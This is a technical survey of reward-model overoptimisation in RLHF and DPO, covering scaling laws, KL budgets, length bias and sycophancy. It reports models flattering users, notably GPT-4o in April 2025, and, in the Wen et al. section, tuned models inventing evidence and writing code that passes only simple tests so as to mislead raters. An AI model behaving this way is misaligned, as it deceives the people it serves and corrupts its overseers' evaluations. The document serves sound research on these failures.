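If a DPO policy's validation loss rises above its starting value of 0.693, its implicit rewards predict new labels worse than assigning each answer a 50% probability would, even if its accuracy is above 50%. To check whether the problem is only overconfidence, a team can divide all the reward gaps by a single constant, chosen to minimise the loss on the validation pairs. If the loss then returns to its earlier minimum, the policy probably still ranks the answers as well as it did at that minimum.

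The DPO loss already uses the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so tracking them separately needs no extra computation. Plotting them by type of prompt helps, because the average can hide a serious problem in one group of pairs. When both fall, a team should read what the policy now writes. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, a few sampled answers to the unsafe prompts would have shown that the model had begun to comply.

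Training two or more models on separate parts of the data and recording where they disagree can also reveal estimation error. Formenti and colleagues trained five preference models on different prompts from UltraFeedback, with labels from a language model. The models' average prediction was right for 92.0% of unseen comparisons in the tenth where they disagreed least, and 59.4% in the tenth where they disagreed most. This method misses any mistake that all the models share.

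## How far a reward model can be optimised for a given amount of data

A reward model that chooses well between two answers can still choose badly among 10,000. The more answers a team samples, the more likely it is that the top answer scored highly because of one of the reward model's mistakes. A reward model trained on fewer pairs makes more mistakes, so answers should start getting worse after less optimisation. Measuring how much less requires judging the true quality of answers at many levels of optimisation and for many dataset sizes. Most researchers cannot afford that many human labels, so they use a large reward model in place of the raters.

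### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that most later studies copy. It has four steps:

1. Choose a large reward model to supply the gold reward. Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters.
2. Draw pairs of answers from a starting policy and label each pair with the gold model, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score. They made 100,000 pairs and kept a tenth for validation.
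3. Train smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels. Theirs had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Optimise against a proxy with best-of-N or PPO, and plot the gold reward of the resulting answers against their KL divergence from the starting policy.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows from N alone:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Best-of-10 is therefore 1.4 nats from the starting policy, and best-of-1,000 is 5.9 nats away.

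One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it chose an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it chose a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores for a single prompt vary erratically, but their average over many prompts rises smoothly and then falls.

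### Where the curve peaks

Gao and colleagues described the curves with the distance $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and measured gold reward in standard deviations. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\gamma$ is how strongly further optimisation works against it. (Gao and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\gamma$, but here $\beta$ already stands for the price of KL divergence.)

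The best-of-N curve is a parabola in $d$. Its slope, $\alpha - 2\gamma d$, is zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\gamma}, \qquad \text{where } R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\gamma}$$

The expression for $d^*$ gives the distance at which the gold score peaks, although one caption in the paper labels it as the maximum score itself. The KL divergence at the peak is $d^{*2}$, and at four times that divergence the gain in gold score has fallen to zero.

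If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\gamma$ were 0.25 (invented values), the gain would peak at one standard deviation, at a distance of 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to best-of-148. Best-of-8,192 would require 55 times as many answers and gain only 0.83 standard deviations. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$.

These formulas are empirical descriptions that Gao and colleagues found by trying several shapes. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of optimisation, because its slope there is infinite. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, but it also predicted the result well when they later ran N = 60,000, about 10 nats from the initial policy.

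A KL budget found with one method doesn't carry over to another. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO used far more KL than best-of-N, both to reach its peak gold reward and to fall from it. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL. They also found that a KL penalty in PPO worked like early stopping. It kept the model closer to the initial policy, but gold reward at any given KL distance was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

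Random error in the proxy can explain why gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only one point above average on gold, and noise accounts for the other point. With less noise, more of the proxy gain would be a gain in gold score. In this model, though, optimising the proxy further never lowers the average gold reward.

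Something else must cause the fall, and Gao and colleagues think it is mainly answers unlike those in the training pairs, such as much longer ones.

### Gao and colleagues' data sweep

Gao and colleagues fixed the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons to see how the curve depends on data. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, proxies of every size they tried barely did better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little.

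Small datasets also mean fewer training updates, so they checked whether the proxies had simply been trained too briefly. The table gives the validation loss, which would be 0.693 at chance.

| Training | Validation loss | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one epoch | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four epochs | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one epoch | 0.655 | 0.038 |

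Training for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons did not raise the gold score. Training for one epoch on 8,000 comparisons used the same number of updates and did much better, so the gain in this experiment came from new comparisons.

Gao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ followed smooth trends as the number of proxy parameters changed, so they could predict the peak for a new model size. The constants varied less regularly with the amount of data, and the team did not find a clean law for that relationship.

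The survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024) gives 2,000 preference pairs as the minimum for PPO, whatever the size of the reward model, but the experiment doesn't support so general a rule. Gao and colleagues found the threshold in reward models built on GPT-3 models of up to 3 billion parameters, with one kind of prompt and one way of making pairs. They also noted that other results inside OpenAI contradicted their finding that larger models don't cross the threshold with fewer pairs. Askell and colleagues' large models already benefited from extra pretraining when fine-tuned on only 500 pairs, which would be hard to explain if 500 pairs taught them nothing.

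How a team makes its pairs also affects how many it needs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) reports an experiment that used answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a public reward model as the gold model. For each prompt, the researchers drew N answers and paired the best one with either a random one or the worst. With 2,048 pairs and N at 16, the proxy was as accurate as with 8,192 pairs and N at 2. A real team would save less work, because a gold model picks the best of 16 answers automatically, whereas human raters would need many more judgements per pair. The experiment measured only accuracy on unseen pairs, not how the proxies performed under optimisation.

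### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues, whose learning curves appeared in the section on dataset size, tried to find the missing law for how far a policy should move from its starting point for a given number of comparisons. They began with a simplified model that they could solve.

In this model, every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ (no longer the logistic function). Each answer suits a new prompt with probability $p$. The dataset contains $M$ comparisons, and whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about the rewards or the new prompt. The policy may move at most $K$ nats from a starting policy that also knows nothing about rewards. Its expected gain in gold reward, $\Delta$, then has a ceiling:

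$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The ceiling combines a limit from the KL budget with a limit from the data, and whichever is lower applies.

The KL limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Rewards for answers from the starting policy are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. By a standard inequality, moving $K$ nats can raise their average by at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, for any positive $t$. This bound is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives the limit. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by $k$ standard deviations therefore takes at least $k^2/2$ nats, and shifting the whole distribution up takes exactly that many. The limit agrees with the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues saw at small distances. It also implies that, if gold rewards are normal, their $\alpha$ for best-of-N can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41).

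The data limit comes from counting answers. $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ different answers. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside the data gains nothing on average. About $2pM$ of the answers in the data suit the new prompt. The policy can't do better than pick the best of these, and the best of $n$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the policy's option to ignore the data and gain nothing.

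The table works this out for $p = 0.01$. Its last column gives the best-of-N whose KL divergence equals the data term.

| Comparisons | Suitable answers in the data | Data term (nats) | Ceiling on the gain | Matching best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.0 | 2.5σ | 56 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 5.3 | 3.3σ | about 545 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ | about 5,400 |

A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only a little over 50%. With 1,000 comparisons, going from best-of-56 to best-of-1,000 increases the KL divergence by 2.9 nats, but the ceiling stays at 2.5σ because it is limited by the amount of data.

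The value of $p$ matters as much as the number of comparisons, since the formula contains only their product. If $p$ were 0.1, 1,000 comparisons would have the same ceiling as 10,000 in the table. But when $pM$ is large, doubling the data adds about $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, to the data term, almost regardless of $p$. Doubling N adds about the same amount to the KL divergence of best-of-N, so the number of answers worth drawing should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

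A ceiling is useful only if a policy can get near it. Aouad and colleagues show that one can, by choosing the comparisons cleverly. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair once. With 100,000 comparisons, this ranks 447 answers completely, and the policy picks the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. Its gain is at least a constant times

$$\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

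Noisy Bradley-Terry labels change only the constant. As the KL budget and the data both grow, the best such gain comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling. But the guarantee requires $p\sqrt{2M} \geq 4$, which for $p = 0.01$ means at least 80,000 comparisons. For the datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 in the table, the proof does not show that a policy can get close to the ceiling.

### How well the experiments support it

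Aouad and colleagues used their learning curves to test the predicted shape. They tried both best-of-N and exponential tilting. Exponential tilting weights each of the 8,192 sampled answers by the exponential of its proxy score, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. The table shows the share of variance each curve explained in four of their ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M |
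|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

With noisy labels, the logarithm fits the smallest proxy slightly better than the square root of the logarithm does, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two is right. The choice matters mostly for predictions beyond the tested range. For a dataset 100 times the largest one tested, the logarithm predicts a further gain equal to 74% of the rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, while the square root of the logarithm predicts 59%.

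There are stronger reasons not to treat the fit as confirmation of the theory. With 300 pairs per prompt, the smallest dataset covers just two prompts, and the curve shows only the benefit of adding more prompts. Collecting more pairs for the same prompts might give quite different results. The models trained on smaller datasets also got fewer updates. Gao and colleagues' comparison of epochs suggests that more updates alone don't help much, but they used different models and batches.

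The experiment also tested only how high the peak is. The theory's advice about the KL budget concerns where the peak is, and Aouad and colleagues did not fit a curve for that. They also could not have observed a peak beyond 8 nats, because they searched only up to best-of-8,192.

Nobody has measured $p$, and it's not obvious how to. The theory assumes that data help with a new prompt only if some of the compared answers suit it. Every test prompt in the experiment came with newly sampled answers, so the theory, taken literally, would predict almost no gain. Real reward models gain because they learn features that carry over to answers outside their training data. Aouad and colleagues present $p$ as a stylised stand-in for this kind of generalisation. But the proof of the ceiling assumes that rewards are independent, and a real reward model could exceed the ceiling whatever value of $p$ one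 assumes. Gold rewards for the four prompts they examined were also not quite normally distributed, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

The fall after the peak doesn't follow from the ceiling either. The proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the data. With this proxy, more optimisation can't lower the expected gold reward, so the curve would rise and then level off. The fall occurs with trained reward models because their scores differ from this ideal. For instance, they can be confident about answers on which they have almost no evidence. A team could in principle reduce the fall without new labels by making its reward model less confident about such answers, but the ceiling would remain.

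### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO overoptimises even though it trains no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss is zero once the margin is large enough. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 judged whether the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

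With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When $\beta$ was low and the policy could move far from the reference model, the best checkpoint usually came a quarter of the way through the single epoch, after 23,000 of the 92,000 pairs, and later training made the policy worse. The later checkpoints had seen more pairs but had also moved further from the reference model. The experiment can't separate these two effects, so it doesn't show that using fewer pairs is better. When this pattern appears, trying a higher $\beta$ is a reasonable first step before discarding any data.

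Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but not one particular equation.

IPO stayed closer to the reference model and overoptimised less, as its finite target would suggest. With the 6.9B model, its performance fell little or not at all. The 1B model did worst: it moved much further from the reference model at the same $\beta$ and began to deteriorate almost immediately.

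Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the many possible answers that the data leave out. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains one label preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when training has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. A policy can achieve this by giving each of them a probability of one half, or by giving nearly all the probability to C, which no rater has seen. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so many policies fit them equally well.

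They also looked at length, because human raters often prefer longer summaries. For each model, they measured how much of the variation in implicit reward a linear fit on length could explain, using the model's own answers to unseen prompts. Length explained more for the 1B model than for the larger ones, and more when the KL budget was small. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget learns the simplest feature that fits the labels. If so, a tight KL budget protects against drift but may leave a model relying more heavily on length. Adding a length penalty changed the shape of the curve but didn't remove the fall.

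GPT-4 was the gold standard in these tests but had not provided the labels. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) comes closer to the original design because, in its summarisation experiment, one gold reward model both labelled the pairs and judged the results. The experiment used three random seeds to show the variation between runs. With a low $\beta$, a version of DPO that reweights the training pairs by importance sampling stayed at a much lower KL divergence than the other methods and did not overoptimise.

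### Later tests with trained policies

Best-of-N selects only from answers sampled from the starting policy. Training can lead the policy to produce new answers, which may exploit errors in the reward model that best-of-N would never reach.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained policies with PPO over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. They then trained a new proxy reward model, followed by a new policy. The models were small (70 or 160 million parameters for the proxies and 410 million for the policy), but they ran most settings with eight seeds.

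One experiment compared training the reward model on all the preference pairs collected so far with training it on a sample from every round. By the fourth round, this meant 4,000 pairs against 1,000. Using all the pairs gave much higher gold rewards than the alternatives, and sampling gave the worst result when each policy also started from the previous one. Overoptimisation weakened from round to round, although some remained after the fourth. The pairs came from successive policies, so the extra data also covered the answers that optimisation produced. Part of the benefit may therefore come from better coverage rather than from more pairs.

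Gao and colleagues had predicted that if the constants in their formula stay the same and each of $k$ such rounds covers an equal share of the distance $d$, the final gold reward rises by $\gamma d \log k$. Going from one round to two then adds more than twice as much as going from three to four. Wolf and colleagues found that most methods gained less after the third round, but this agrees only roughly with the prediction because their proxies also improved between rounds.

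*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the most recent test, concerns creative writing. Its proxies are language models that read two stories and state which is better. The proxies learned from about 21,800 pairs of stories labelled by a gold model with 32 billion parameters. The policies learned by online DPO, a form of iterative DPO in which the proxy labels new pairs from the current policy at every update.

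Accuracy on fixed pairs poorly predicted which proxy would train the best policy. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of a 4B proxy during its training. The copy that agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of validation pairs produced a better policy than the final one, which agreed on 82.3%. Rafailov and colleagues had similarly found that, among DPO models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward had almost no relation to the win rate. Gao and colleagues had suggested that proxies with equal validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, but they had only weak evidence. Accuracy can therefore keep rising along a learning curve without the proxy becoming safer to optimise.

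Training a proxy on gold labels could also help a policy stopped at its peak but hurt one optimised for longer. The policies' ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. With a 4B proxy trained to reason before giving its verdict, the policy's gold rating reached 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with the same 4B model, but without the gold-label training, was rated 542.

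In online experiments by Raychev and colleagues, widening the KL budget by lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122. The policies had moved less than one nat by then, according to smoothed measurements, so they may not have reached the peak in gold rating. The experiments don't show how that peak moves with the amount of data, because Raychev and colleagues did not vary the amount.

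### What a gold model leaves out

When a gold model provides the labels, they are correct by definition. If it scores long answers higher, long answers are better in that experiment, and a proxy that learns to score them higher is correct. The design therefore rules out systematic label error, and every gap between proxy and gold comes from limited data, the proxy's limits or the way it was trained. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. With human labels, true quality could fall even if the proxy matched its raters perfectly, so the curves probably overstate the benefit of more data.

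The gold model can also resemble the proxies too closely. Gao and colleagues built their gold model and all their proxies on GPT-3, and they warn that correlations between reward models might make their results unrepresentative. Raychev and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the choice of gold model. According to their gold model, proxies that gave only a verdict trained better policies than proxies that reasoned first. In two settings, the lead at the peak was 135 and 269 Elo points, which would normally mean winning about 69% and 82% of direct comparisons.

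They showed 40 pairs of stories from each setting to a different and much larger judge, which preferred the policy with the higher gold rating in 17 cases (43%) and 25 cases (63%) respectively. Even with so few comparisons, both results are clearly below what the gold ratings imply. In the first setting, 94% of the higher-rated policy's stories began with the same line. A policy can evidently overoptimise a gold model too, and then the gold curve keeps rising after readers would have stopped seeing improvement.

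The design is more reliable for comparing proxies under one gold standard. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models trained on the same 40,000 pairs, using best-of-N up to N = 405, or 5 nats. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gave the highest proxy scores to the answers it chose, but those answers had the lowest gold scores. A team without a gold model would see only the proxy scores, which are not a reliable basis for deciding which reward model to trust.

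### Finding a KL budget for a particular dataset

No published formula gives a safe KL divergence for a given number of comparisons. The data-size constants in Gao and colleagues' experiment were irregular, and Aouad and colleagues' formula needs a value for $p$. A team has to find its own limit, and doing so with best-of-N takes fairly little compute because it requires no policy training.

The team could draw 256 answers to each of 300 unseen prompts and find the answer the proxy scores highest among the first 4, the first 16, the first 64 and all 256. Raters would then compare the top answer from each sample size with the top answer from the next. Gold reward is still rising as long as raters prefer the answer from the larger sample, and it is at or near its peak once they no longer do. This takes at most 900 comparisons, and the standard error of each preference rate is about 3 percentage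 points, so the test would miss a small gain or loss. Raters who share the original labellers' biases would also miss the errors those biases cause.

If the team later doubles the dataset with pairs of the same kind, the limit on N should roughly double too under the theory. That is a reasonable first guess, but nobody has tested it on human labels. It shouldn't be converted into a KL limit for PPO or DPO, which use KL divergence differently. For those methods, the team can save checkpoints at increasing KL divergence and have raters compare their answers in the same way.

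## Errors that more preference data do not remove

Human raters, unlike a gold model, can share a habit that makes their labels wrong, such as choosing the longer of two equally good answers. More labels from the same raters then reinforce this error in the reward model.

### A worked example with length

Suppose that raters who compare two equally good answers choose the longer one 60% of the time. A reward model fits their labels best by giving the longer answer a bonus of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. With $n$ labels on such pairs, the standard error of the estimated bonus is

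$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \times 0.6 \times 0.4}}$$

| Labels | 95% interval for the length bonus |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 to 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 to 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.401 to 0.409 |

When raters habitually favour one of two equally good kinds of answer, the correct reward bonus for the favoured kind is zero. Collecting a million labels instead of 100, which barely rule out a bonus of zero, gives a very precise estimate of the raters' habit.

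Because of this bonus, tuning makes long answers more common. If the reference model writes long and short answers equally often, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of a long answer by $\exp(0.41/\beta)$. With $\beta$ at 1, the policy writes long answers 60% of the time, as often as raters choose them. With $\beta$ at 0.5 the share is 69%, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 it is 98%. Best-of-8 returns a long answer whenever at least one of the eight is long, which happens 99.6% of the time.

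In best-of-N sampling, any positive bonus for length, however small, decides the choice between equally good answers. A large dataset can therefore do more harm than a small one. If raters choose the longer answer only 51% of the time, the shorter answer will still win the majority in about 38% of sets of 100 labels, so the direction of the learned bias is close to random. With 100,000 labels, the longer answer will almost certainly win the majority.

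The length bonus can also outweigh a real difference in quality. If 55% of raters prefer the better of two equally long answers, the corresponding gap in score is 0.20. If the worse answer is instead longer and the two effects add, it scores 0.20 higher than the better one.

Held-out pairs from the same raters won't reveal the length bias, because their labels contain it too. On pairs of equal quality, a reward model with the length bonus agrees with 60% of the labels, compared with 50% for a model without it. Learning the bias therefore raises held-out accuracy, which looks like improvement on a learning curve.

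Random mistakes, by contrast, weaken preferences without reversing them, as in the label-swapping test, so collecting more labels still establishes which answer is better. Preferences between equally good answers still split evenly, and longer answers gain no advantage. Lowering $\beta$ can offset much of the weakening.

Asking several raters about each pair reduces random mistakes but strengthens a shared bias. If each rater independently chooses the longer answer 60% of the time, a majority of three chooses it 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73%. If a team keeps only the pairs on which three raters agree, 77% of the labels favour the longer answer, which triples the bonus for length to 1.22. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that checking whether raters agree doesn't remove bias from working conditions that affect many of them in the same way.

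### Length and formatting in real data

The length bias in real labels may be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines human preference data in which preferred answers are only slightly longer on average. But a small bias in the labels can have a large effect on the policy, as the example showed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight length bias in the preference data.

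*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 answer pairs from Skywork, a collection that developers have used to train many public reward models. When only one answer had a list-like structure, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These rates don't prove a bias, because answers with lists may also have better content.

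To separate the two, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They scored these pairs with four reward models trained on Skywork data, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

The reward models disagreed with the majority of the three people on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for lists, because people liked lists too. Averaged over five features, the correlation between having a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

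The reward models therefore weren't simply copying a general human preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models exaggerate weak patterns in their training data. Part of the exaggeration comes from how the study counted choices. A reward model that had learned the 65.5% preference for structure exactly would still choose the structured answer every time two answers were otherwise equal, because it always chooses the answer with the higher score.

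A very small share of biased pairs may be enough to bias a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), adding less than 1% biased data to a debiased dataset gave reward models a strong format bias, which iterative DPO and PPO then exploited. One likely reason is that only pairs whose answers differ in format provide evidence about format. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 1% is 1,000 labels that all favour the same format, and there may be few other pairs to counter them.

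Developers who try to remove a bias can create the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each question had a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a correct one padded to about 480. An older reward model did better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to discourage wordiness, did worse, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a padded right one. All five also scored confident wrong answers above hesitant wrong ones. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

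A preference for long or well-formatted answers may or may not be an error, depending on what the team wants. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, notes that many such effects reflect human judgement rather than annotation mistakes, which makes them hard to eliminate during data collection. It adds that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully. The dataset records the same label whether a user chose the longer answer for its detail or looked only at its length.

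### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means affirming a user's view even when it is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed the case of unlimited preference labels. The reward model then has no estimation error, so any sycophancy it rewards comes from the raters or from the model's inability to represent their preferences.

When a prompt contains a false belief, an answer can agree with it or correct it. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in average reward between the two kinds of answer equals the average log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing one. If this average is positive, light tuning makes the policy agree more often.

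The average log-odds in favour of agreement can be negative even when raters usually prefer the agreeing answer. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes in nine tenths of the comparisons and 1% in the other tenth, where the correcting answer is excellent. The average log-odds is then −0.09, so light tuning makes the policy agree less often. With heavier tuning, the highest-scoring answers of each kind matter most, and a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make the policy agree more often instead.

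How often the tuned model agrees with a false belief also depends on the starting model. If every agreeing answer has an advantage of 0.41 and $\beta$ is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by 58. A model that agreed 20% of the time before tuning would then agree 94% of the time, while one that agreed 0.1% of the time would then agree 5% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

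The reward therefore favoured correction on most prompts. The experiment doesn't show that the raters were at fault on the rest, since a reward model that can't identify the right answer may use the user's suggestion as evidence of what it is.

Fein and colleagues ruled out that explanation by keeping only the questions that each reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. The table shows how often, on those questions, the reward model favoured the answer that agreed with the user's suggestion. The ideal share is 0% for wrong suggestions and 100% for right ones.

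| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | nearly 100% |

The two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B are the same size but differ by 27 points on wrong suggestions. They come from different developers, so the preference data or the training method probably accounts for much of the difference.

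Replacing human raters with a language model could make sycophancy worse. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the more sycophantic of two responses about half the time, while language-model judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. However, the experiment tested flattery in reply to opinions, and people may be more easily swayed when they share a user's factual mistake.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that this kind of self-agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If they are right, ratings from a product's own users, which are the easiest preference data to collect in bulk, would also be particularly risky to use.

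### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which such ratings may have contributed to sycophancy. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began a full rollback on 28 April.

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the GPT‑4o update, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals it uses to shape its models, but did not explain what the update had changed.

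The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once and that this update had added another, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considered the new signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

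Before the release, offline evaluations were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

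The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on users' approval. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users approve of flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on all three, at least in the short term.

OpenAI did not blame the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company's "early assessment" was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI didn't publish the number of ratings, the weight it gave them or a test with only the ratings removed, so it is unknown how much they contributed or whether using fewer would have done less harm.

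### Answers that convince raters without being right

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they don't notice the error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using older models based on Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek Coder 7B.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tuned it with PPO, once against a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and once against one trained on people's judgements of this task. The other task was programming, for which there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. The team had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own, so the team rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests.

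People then judged whether the answers were correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The error rate is the share of their judgements that were wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

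Tuning hardly increased the share of correct answers. With the task-specific reward, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The tuned models cherry-picked evidence from the passage or invented it, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests.

This problem affects any team that labels the tuned policy's answers after each round, because those answers can be harder to judge than the ones in the original dataset. Once raters accept more than half of the wrong answers, adding raters and taking the majority makes the labels worse. These raters had only minutes, so more time might help, although tuning on the task-specific reward, which was based on judgements made with no time limit, still made wrong answers more convincing.

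### More prompts for the same reward

When a team gives PPO more unlabelled prompts, each one is another opportunity to exploit the reward model's systematic errors.

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added five million prompts to an original one million, covering mathematics, coding, creative writing and other tasks. The larger set brought no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then gradually fell.

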